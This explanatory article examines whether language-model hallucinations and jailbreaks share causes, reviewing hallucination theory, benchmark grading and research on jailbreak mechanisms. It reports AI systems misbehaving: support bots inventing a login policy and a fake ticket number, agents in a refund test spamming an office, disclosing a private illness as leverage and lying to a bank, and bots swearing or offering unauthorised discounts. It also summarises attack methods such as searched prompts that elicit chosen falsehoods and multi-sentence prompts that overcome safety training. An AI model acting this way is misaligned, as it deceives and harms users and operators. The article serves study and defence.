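# Are factual errors and jailbreaks in language models one problem or two?

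## What are the two problems, and what would make them one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to write replies to requests. Chatbots, shopping assistants and customer-support bots run on these models, which fail in two familiar ways. The *correctness problem* is that models give false or unsupported answers in ordinary use, such as describing a company policy that does not exist. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The *jailbreak problem* is that someone can word a request so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse.

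Researchers have typically treated the two failures as unrelated, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*. If the failures share a cause, one fix might work for both, and a test of one would reveal something about the other. If they don't, a company that has cut its chatbot's error rate has learned little about what the chatbot will do when a customer tries to jailbreak it.

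### How a model answers and declines

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jin and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* as the product of these steps:

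p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. That probability doesn't show whether the answer is true or permitted. Correct, false and forbidden answers all have some probability, and training changes which of them are likely.

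Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it computes) so that it gives a high probability to each next token in a large collection of text. This rewards fluent continuation, but it rewards accuracy only where accurate text usually follows. In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests with good responses, then scoring its own responses and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *H-Neurons* that this stage often favours answers that look helpful, sometimes at the expense of an honest refusal.

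Later training also teaches a model to *decline*, meaning to withhold an answer for any reason. In a *knowledge refusal*, the model declines because it lacks the information to answer or because the question is unanswerable. In a *safety refusal*, it declines because an answer would break a safety or usage rule. The two can look alike, since "I can't help with that" could express either. Users get hallucinations when knowledge refusals are too rare and forbidden answers when safety refusals fail. Gao and colleagues call the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety *over-compliance*. A model with that tendency would be weak at both kinds of refusal.

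The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, then adds its own instructions, usually in a system prompt that the user does not see. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* gives the example of a fast-food assistant told to discuss only menu items. The topics, actions and commitments that an operator permits are the *product bounds*. A system prompt enforces these bounds only weakly, because the model interprets both the operator's rules and the user's message as language. According to Fast Company, this makes it nearly impossible to anticipate every phrase a determined user might try.

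Some of the evidence on whether the failures are related comes from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. A neuron is one small unit of this computation, and its activation is its value on a particular input. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

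Each such list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An *activation direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as intent to refuse. To look for a property, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads it from the activations. A probe that works shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. *Steering* tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers add or subtract an activation direction while the model runs and see what behaviour changes.

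### Two differences at once

The usual comparison is between an innocent user who receives a wrong fact and an attacker who extracts forbidden instructions. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, makes this comparison. It describes hallucinations as spontaneous errors that arise when a model receives unfamiliar or incomplete input, and jailbreaks as the work of attackers who craft an input to get harmful content. The survey finds "clear distinctions" between the two in trigger and intent.

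But these two cases differ in both what is wrong with the output and how it came about. The factual error is false and accidental, while the jailbreak output is forbidden and someone worked to get it. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show which difference matters. Varying the differences separately gives four combinations, and real examples exist of each.

| | Nobody set out to cause it | Someone deliberately provoked it |
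|---|---|---|
| **False output** | A software company's support bot makes up a login policy | Altered prompts draw a chosen falsehood from a model; chatbots repeat a planted web page as fact |
| **Forbidden output** | Assistants chasing a train refund send spam and leak medical details | A delivery firm's bot swears on request; a shopping assistant lists places to get dangerous chemicals |

The correctness problem, as people usually describe it, belongs in the top left cell and the jailbreak problem in the bottom right, so the usual comparison is between problems that differ in both row and column.

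*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were being logged out when they switched devices. One customer wrote to support with an ordinary question and wanted a true answer. "Sam", a bot, replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a co-founder apologised publicly.

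Air Canada's chatbot is the more famous example, but it is a less certain fit for the cell. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal also noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot. It may not have been a language model, in which case the case is evidence about liability but not about hallucination.

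Provoked falsehoods get less attention. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) began with common-sense questions that models had answered correctly. They wrote a false answer to each by swapping out a subject, verb or object, then used a program to search for a prompt that would make the model give that exact answer. The program either replaced a few tokens in the original question or started from random tokens and ended with a prompt that means nothing to a human reader. Human judges decided whether the model had given the false answer.

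When it replaced a few tokens, the search succeeded 92.31% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 53.85% on LLaMA2-7B-chat, both small open models of the time. When it started from random tokens, it succeeded 80.77% and 30.77% of the time. All four figures are multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of 26 questions or a multiple of 26, so the second decimal place means little. The effect is still large enough to be hard to dismiss for those two models, but it isn't direct evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

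Yao and colleagues go further and suggest that hallucination may be "another view of adversarial examples", meaning inputs that someone has altered to make a model err. They support this with a theorem that one can get any chosen output from an attention block, the component through which a model draws on other parts of the text, by changing the numbers that represent the input. But the proof replaces the numbers for every input token with those of the wanted token, rather than altering them slightly, and users can only type tokens, not set the numbers directly. The experiments do show that an attacker can cause a model to produce falsehoods. They don't explain the Cursor case, because nobody had altered that customer's question to mislead the model.

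A falsehood can also be planted without access to the model. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, put an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recounts that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A rival reporter tried to take the title from him with her own article and failed, so the trick doesn't always work. Calling this a "hallucination" also stretches the word, because the systems were repeating a false source.

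Forbidden output that nobody asked for is the least familiar cell. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an experiment by Vals AI, a company that tests models, in which six AI assistants had to recover a £350 fare after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. Grok 4.7 spammed a parliamentary office 50 times, one assistant disclosed a private family illness to five companies as leverage, and Gemini lied to a bank, which made its output false as well as forbidden. An impossible goal is a kind of pressure, so these breaches were unprovoked only in the sense that nobody had worded the request to obtain them.

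In the last cell, a customer of the delivery firm DPD who could not find his parcel asked its chatbot for a poem about how bad the company was, and then asked it to swear. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the bot replied that it wasn't allowed to curse, then cursed anyway. DPD blamed an error after a system update. That explanation is compatible with the customer having played a part, since an update may loosen a restriction that a user then tests.

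Swearing breaches product bounds, and many models will swear if the operator allows it. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus failed more seriously. Fast Company reports that it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. Breaching an operator's instructions and breaching trained safety rules may need different explanations, even though both are in the bottom row.

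Some cases fit more than one cell. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a story that a small British shop owner posted on Reddit in February 2026, about a customer who spent an hour persuading a support bot to offer an 80% discount. The bot had no authority to grant discounts, and the code it issued did not work. If the owner's account is right, the output was false, provoked and outside the bot's authority. Such stories need checking, though. Fast Company also reports that viral posts about McDonald's and Chipotle support bots writing computer code appear to have been fakes.

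### Average-case and worst-case error

The two columns of the table call for different arithmetic. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which a model fails, whether by stating a falsehood or by giving a forbidden answer. *Average-case error* is the failure rate over the inputs that ordinary users send:

average-case error = P(x is in F), for x drawn from ordinary use

*Worst-case error* asks whether any permitted input causes failure, given someone who searches for it:

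worst-case error = 1 if F contains any permitted input, and 0 otherwise

Suppose *F* accounts for one input in a million. A company whose bot handles a million ordinary queries should expect about one failure. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. But somebody who has found an input in *F* can send it again and again, and the model will fail every time. That person can also pass it on. If the company now repairs half of *F*, average-case error falls by half, while worst-case error stays at 1. (Real models choose tokens partly at random, so an input may fail only some of the time. A persistent user can then simply repeat it.)

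None of this depends on whether the failure is a factual error or a jailbreak. A model can have a low hallucination rate on ordinary questions and still reliably state a particular falsehood when given a certain prompt, which is roughly the situation Yao and colleagues engineered. Similarly, a model might almost never produce forbidden content for ordinary users but reliably produce it for the few who know how to prompt for it.

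Researchers tend to choose a measure according to the problem they are studying. They commonly report hallucination as a rate over a set of questions, and jailbreaks by *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial or harmful prompts that get a forbidden answer. Chen and colleagues define it as successful attacks divided by attempts. Both measures are therefore averages, but comparing them for a given model is difficult because they are taken over very different sets of prompts, and those used for attack success rate are chosen for their hostility. An attack success rate of 2% on one such set neither bounds the worst case nor predicts what ordinary users will encounter.

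Hallucinations can also inflate the measured success rate of jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues warn that a model under attack may respond with nonsense that looks dangerous, such as instructions that would not work. A grader that checks only whether the response looks dangerous will count this hallucination as a successful jailbreak.

### Five senses of "one problem"

The claim that factual errors and jailbreaks are one problem can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

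The weakest claim is that factual errors and jailbreaks are the *same symptom*. Jin and colleagues write that both reflect a loss of control over a model's behaviour, which is hard to dispute but explains little, because different causes can produce the same symptom. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* similarly traces the Air Canada and DPD incidents to "the same underlying failure", meaning that companies launched chatbots without adequate oversight. Two products could share that failure even if they had nothing in common internally.

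A *same training cause* would be a feature of training that produces both failures. One obvious candidate is rewarding responses that please people. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* describes a Facebook support bot that gave a user an invented case number. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that if the system optimises for satisfying the user, a fake number is a valid solution. The same reasoning could extend to a user who will accept only a forbidden answer. To test this, one would change the training and see whether both failures become more or less common.

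A stronger claim is that the two share the *same internal mechanism*, meaning that some identifiable part of the model's computation contributes to both false answers and forbidden ones. Gao and colleagues make this claim about a set of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total in the models they studied. The activity of these neurons predicts hallucination, and amplifying them generally makes models more compliant with harmful instructions too. Other researchers are checking this claim, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that the original work did not directly measure how far the sets of neurons for different tasks overlap.

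The two problems could also have the *same repair*, meaning that a fix for one failure also reduces the other. Jin and colleagues report such effects in both directions on two models that handle images and text. Shared repairs are useful, but they are poor evidence of a shared cause. When DPD disabled its chatbot's AI element, it stopped the swearing and also any false delivery dates the bot might have given. A model that declined every request would score perfectly on both hallucination and jailbreaks, but that wouldn't show that the two have the same cause.

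Finally, the failures could have the *same measure*, so that a model's score on one predicts its score on the other. A buyer choosing between models would most like to know whether this is true. The scores could predict each other without a common mechanism, if the developers who work hardest on accuracy also work hardest on safety. Even with a common mechanism, they might not, because other differences between models could outweigh its effect.

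### Where the disagreement lies

Jin and colleagues dispute what they call the conventional view, that hallucinations and jailbreaks have independent causes. Gao and colleagues propose that over-compliance links the two. Chen and colleagues treat them as separate problems, as does *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls hallucination mainly a reliability issue rather than a security issue with active attackers.

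Much of this disagreement is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues base their distinction on trigger and intent, which are mostly facts about the user. Two users with different aims can set off the same weakness in a model, so the distinction could be sound even if the one-problem view is right about mechanism. Sorting by trigger also groups the falsehoods that Yao and colleagues provoked with jailbreaks, which is awkward for anyone who wants the distinction to separate falsehood from forbidden content.

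Chen and colleagues do not keep to the distinction throughout their survey either. Earlier in it, they draw on another paper's argument that errors are unavoidable in language models and call jailbreaking "a structural hallucination". Their reasons are incomplete training data, unreliable retrieval of information and ambiguous language. These are reasons to expect mistakes in general. Chen and colleagues make the two problems one here only by widening "jailbreak" to cover incorrect output of any kind.

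The main disagreement is about causes. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists noisy or biased data, overfitting to spurious patterns in language and poor modelling of uncertainty as common causes of hallucination, but not an urge to satisfy the user. Gao and colleagues hold that a model that guesses is already putting the user's expectation of an answer ahead of the truth. If they are right, making a model less compliant will reduce its false statements as well as its harmful ones. If bad data is the main cause, a model that learned a wrong date will keep stating it even if it is made less compliant.

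## Why do language models state falsehoods?

A model can state a wrong date even if every date in its training text was right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses, even without bad data or an attacker, and that the way developers grade models afterwards does little to stop the guessing.

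### Generating text is at least as hard as checking it

The first half of the argument concerns the *base model*, which is the pretrained model before further training turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements it could produce into a set V of valid ones, including "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model, since real text contains many that it could repeat.

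They then compare two tasks. In generation, the model writes a statement, and its error rate is the probability that the statement falls in E. In classification, the model has to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can do the second task, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The two error rates are related as follows:

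generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a statement. In the first, the classifier accepts an error. That error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to generation error as to classification error.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements. The model gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of what it writes. But they may make up a much larger share of the training text. A model that matches the text has to put about that much probability below the cut-off, and any of it that doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors.

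The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the score-based part of later training.

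The bound can be very tight, as an example with a single birthday shows. Suppose a base model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is below it. It is right about all the wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes its classification error 1/2. With δ equal to 0, the bound implies that generation error is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

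A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The lower bound on the error rate allows for this through δ, which measures miscalibration. If the training text usually gives a date, a model that never gives one is badly miscalibrated, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. A base model can therefore avoid errors by declining to answer, but only by failing at its pretraining task of predicting text.

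### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out some facts from a pattern, such as the spelling of a regular plural, but it can learn a birthday only if the training text includes it. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace classification error with a quantity one can count, the *singleton rate*, which is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once.

Suppose that the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and that 20% of those statements are the only mention of the person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the model remembers every date that was mentioned only once, because the share of single mentions indicates how many birthdays the text left out altogether.

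This is because a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person, in which case a model trained on the rest has never seen the date. For a new birthday question from the same source, the chance that the model has never seen the answer is about the same. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred only once to estimate the probability of seeing something new.

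The full theorem has correction terms too. With *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

generation error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

These terms can matter. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million statements, that minimum falls to about 8%. The questions must also resemble the training text in how often they concern each person, so the 20% figure doesn't predict the error rate of a chatbot whose customers mostly ask about something else.

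The theorem is consistent with the fact that models seldom get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is near zero and the theorem puts no meaningful floor on the error rate. But the theorem does not explain every hallucination. Models often invent academic references, although most publications are mentioned several times online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, suggests that these errors may come from how the model represents its training data.

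Poor representation also explains some mistakes that don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

### When memory runs short

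Other researchers have argued from the theory of computation that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues hold that this is true only of base models. Their example is a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it covered and said "I don't know" to the rest. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucination is not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

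That requires a model to recognise which facts it has learned. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that this takes a lot of memory. They start from a setting that should favour the model, where it is trained on every true fact and everything else counts as false. The facts are random, and there are vastly more plausible falsehoods than facts. The model has to give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, using limited memory.

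One might expect such a model to forget some facts, or to become vaguely unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of the memory under log loss, a standard training measure that punishes confident mistakes heavily. The best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most falsehoods a confidence of zero, and gives the remaining falsehoods exactly the confidence it gives to facts. If *q* is the share of falsehoods that pass for facts, the cost is

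memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

A simple storage scheme helps explain the formula. Instead of storing each fact, it keeps a short fingerprint of the fact, such as a string of 10 bits. Every true claim matches its fingerprint, but a false claim also has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching by accident. Among a million plausible falsehoods, nearly a thousand would look just like facts. Each extra bit per fact halves that number, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero.

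Guo and Li's result limits how well a confidence threshold can prevent hallucination. In the optimal solution, a threshold that accepts any facts also accepts the falsehoods with the same confidence. The result is compatible with the claim that a model can always decline to answer, but a stricter rule for accepting claims reduces hallucination only by rejecting more facts or using more memory. Letting the model look facts up in an outside source relaxes this limit, because its own memory no longer has to hold them.

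In their first experiments, Guo and Li trained very small models from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models did give some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, although their confidences were more spread out than in the ideal solution. They stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or real book numbers, and it stored 14–22% more than the minimum. These results are close to the theory's predictions, given how abstract the theory is, but lists of numbers are about the purest case of facts without a pattern.

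Most knowledge mixes such facts with rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about families implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when facts and rules share the same memory. A model that accepts every true fact and stores *R* nats per fact (one nat is about 1.44 bits) must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of falsehoods. This is Guo and Li's trade-off in different units.

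Learning rules leaves a model less capacity for facts. Suppose a model has room for 5 nats per fact. If it could use all of them for facts, the lowest possible rate of false acceptances would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If learning the rules takes up the equivalent of 2 nats per fact, that minimum rises to e⁻³, or 5%. So as a model learns to reason better about families, it may get worse at telling who is in them.

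Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by training small models on artificial family-style relationships. They kept the numbers of basic and derived facts fixed and varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. At a given model size, more rules led to more false acceptances, and larger models were less affected. They call the evidence qualitative because they did not measure how much memory the models used for rules and how much for facts.

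### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train assistants to hallucinate less, with some success. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades its models slows progress. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Even naming one of 365 dates at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

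"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the other 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

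The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. At 75%, the two choices are worth the same.

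In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that declined every question would have done.

The same experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage developers from reducing false answers. The researchers had each model answer each question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the check raised the scores of all four models.

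Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks favour models that guess over models that admit they don't know, but this doesn't prove that benchmarks are the reason today's models guess. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and compare them.

### Paying a model to decline

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran something closer to that experiment on two small open models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B. It used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving 1 point for a correct answer, deducting 1 point for a wrong one, and varying the reward for "I don't know".

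Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the reward for declining. The table shows this threshold beside the results.

| Reward for declining | Confidence at which answering pays | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined | Granite: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
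| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Both models behaved largely as expected given the incentives. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by declining when the reward for declining is −0.5, and neither model declined. When the reward was 0.3, Granite declined every question. It had answered only 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, so declining them all was its best policy unless it could identify which ones it would get right.

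Qwen did better because it had some ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Before training, without the option to decline, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by nearly 20. That trade might be acceptable for a hospital but not for a quiz app. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

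The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems because Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no such answers to reward. With training, its correct answers rose from about 50% to 66%, but it still declined nothing. Jha and colleagues got it to decline by first training it on examples in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the problems, and its correct answers fell to 35%.

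### How often current models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the company Artificial Analysis, already grades models roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend, although with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Correct answers add points, wrong answers subtract them, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones gets 0. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

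By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's ranking with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined most of the remaining 10%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two times in three. The questions are deliberately hard, so its error rate in everyday use should be much lower.

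The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is this last figure, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the autumn results. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as the lowest, at 1%. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, and it can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly all the others.

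OpenAI's own figures are far lower because it measures something else. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Such large revisions give buyers reason to be wary of comparing hallucination rates across companies.

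### What carries over to jailbreaks

This explanation of hallucination does not directly explain jailbreaks. A forbidden answer may be accurate, and the model may have seen it many times in training, so neither a high singleton rate nor a shortage of memory would account for it. One part of the explanation, the reward for answering, might still apply. A developer who rewards answers but not declining discourages knowledge refusals, and the same pressure could weaken safety refusals unless the developer rewards those separately. Jha and colleagues tested their models on medicine and mathematics but not on harmful requests, so their experiments do not show whether this happens.

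## Why do models trained to refuse still give way?

Safety training teaches a model to withhold material it learned in pretraining. The main explanations of jailbreaks concern why this training fails to cover everything the model can do, and none depends on whether the model's answer is true.

### Conflicting aims and patchy coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023), an influential early account. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train one model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a user can word a request so that the first two aims conflict with the third. Safety training teaches the model to prioritize avoiding harm in the cases its developers thought of, so an attacker looks for a case where another aim takes priority.

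The second cause is that safety training generalises less broadly than capability does. Pretraining covers many languages, formats and styles, while safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests in plain language. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Greater ability can make this worse. Some attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model couldn't decode the requests.

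Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, then leading models. At least one attack worked for every request in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. The explanation helped them find effective attacks, though this doesn't prove it is correct. They also concluded that larger models would not fix the problem unless safety training became as sophisticated as the abilities it was meant to restrain.

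### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) later identified a more specific weakness. The researchers compared small open models before and after safety training and measured how much the training had changed the probability of each token in a reply to a harmful request. Most of the change was in the first few tokens, where a refusal such as "I can't help with that" begins.

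Safety training can make a forbidden answer rare by changing only its opening, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose training cuts the probability of a compliant first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But if anything gets the model past that first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before safety training.

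Conversely, models with no safety training became much safer when the researchers started each reply with a few words of refusal, because a refusal is the natural way to continue such an opening. To make refusal depend on more than the first few words, Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal, and the model then resisted several kinds of attack better. Many models in 2026 write out their reasoning before they reply, so the decision to refuse may now depend less on the opening words.

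### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, developers can't find and remove every such weakness as long as training makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it.

Their theory gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write. The theory then splits the model's output into two components, an ill-behaved one, P₋, with a negative average score, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

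P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model receives a prompt, and it is very small in a well-trained model. One can think of the components as reflecting different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and polite correspondence.

A prompt changes the weights, because some text is more typical of one component than the other. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the ill-behaved component after a prompt *s* is

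α(s) = αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

The prompt s multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by P₋(s)/P₊(s), which is how many times more likely that component is to produce s than the well-behaved one.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the ill-behaved component. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of that component by ten. The table also shows a model in which further training has cut α to one in a billion.

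| Sentences in the prompt | Ill-behaved weight, starting at one in a million | Ill-behaved weight, starting at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 99% | 9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 11 | 99.999% | 99% |

If the well-behaved component scores +1 and the ill-behaved one −0.8, the first model starts with a score of almost +1. After eight sentences its score is 0.99 × (−0.8) + 0.01 × 1, or about −0.78. Making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only three more sentences. In general, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds is about

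ln(1/α) / β

where β is the average gain per sentence in the logarithm of the odds. In this example β is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will bring the model's score as close as one likes to that of the ill-behaved component. With a further assumption about how much the components' likelihoods can vary, the same holds for a model with a protective system prompt, and for a user who can write only a little in each turn. Generating several replies and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee safety either. The proof includes a method for building the prompt, which the researchers used to misalign LLaMA models.

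Anyone can split a model's output into two components, so the equation assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the ill-behaved component stays distinguishable from the well-behaved one. This means that however long the text already is, another sentence from the ill-behaved component must fit that component better than the other by more than β on average. The theory also assumes that every sentence has a true score and that there is enough room for the prompt. It covers only the model, not any separate filters a company puts around it.

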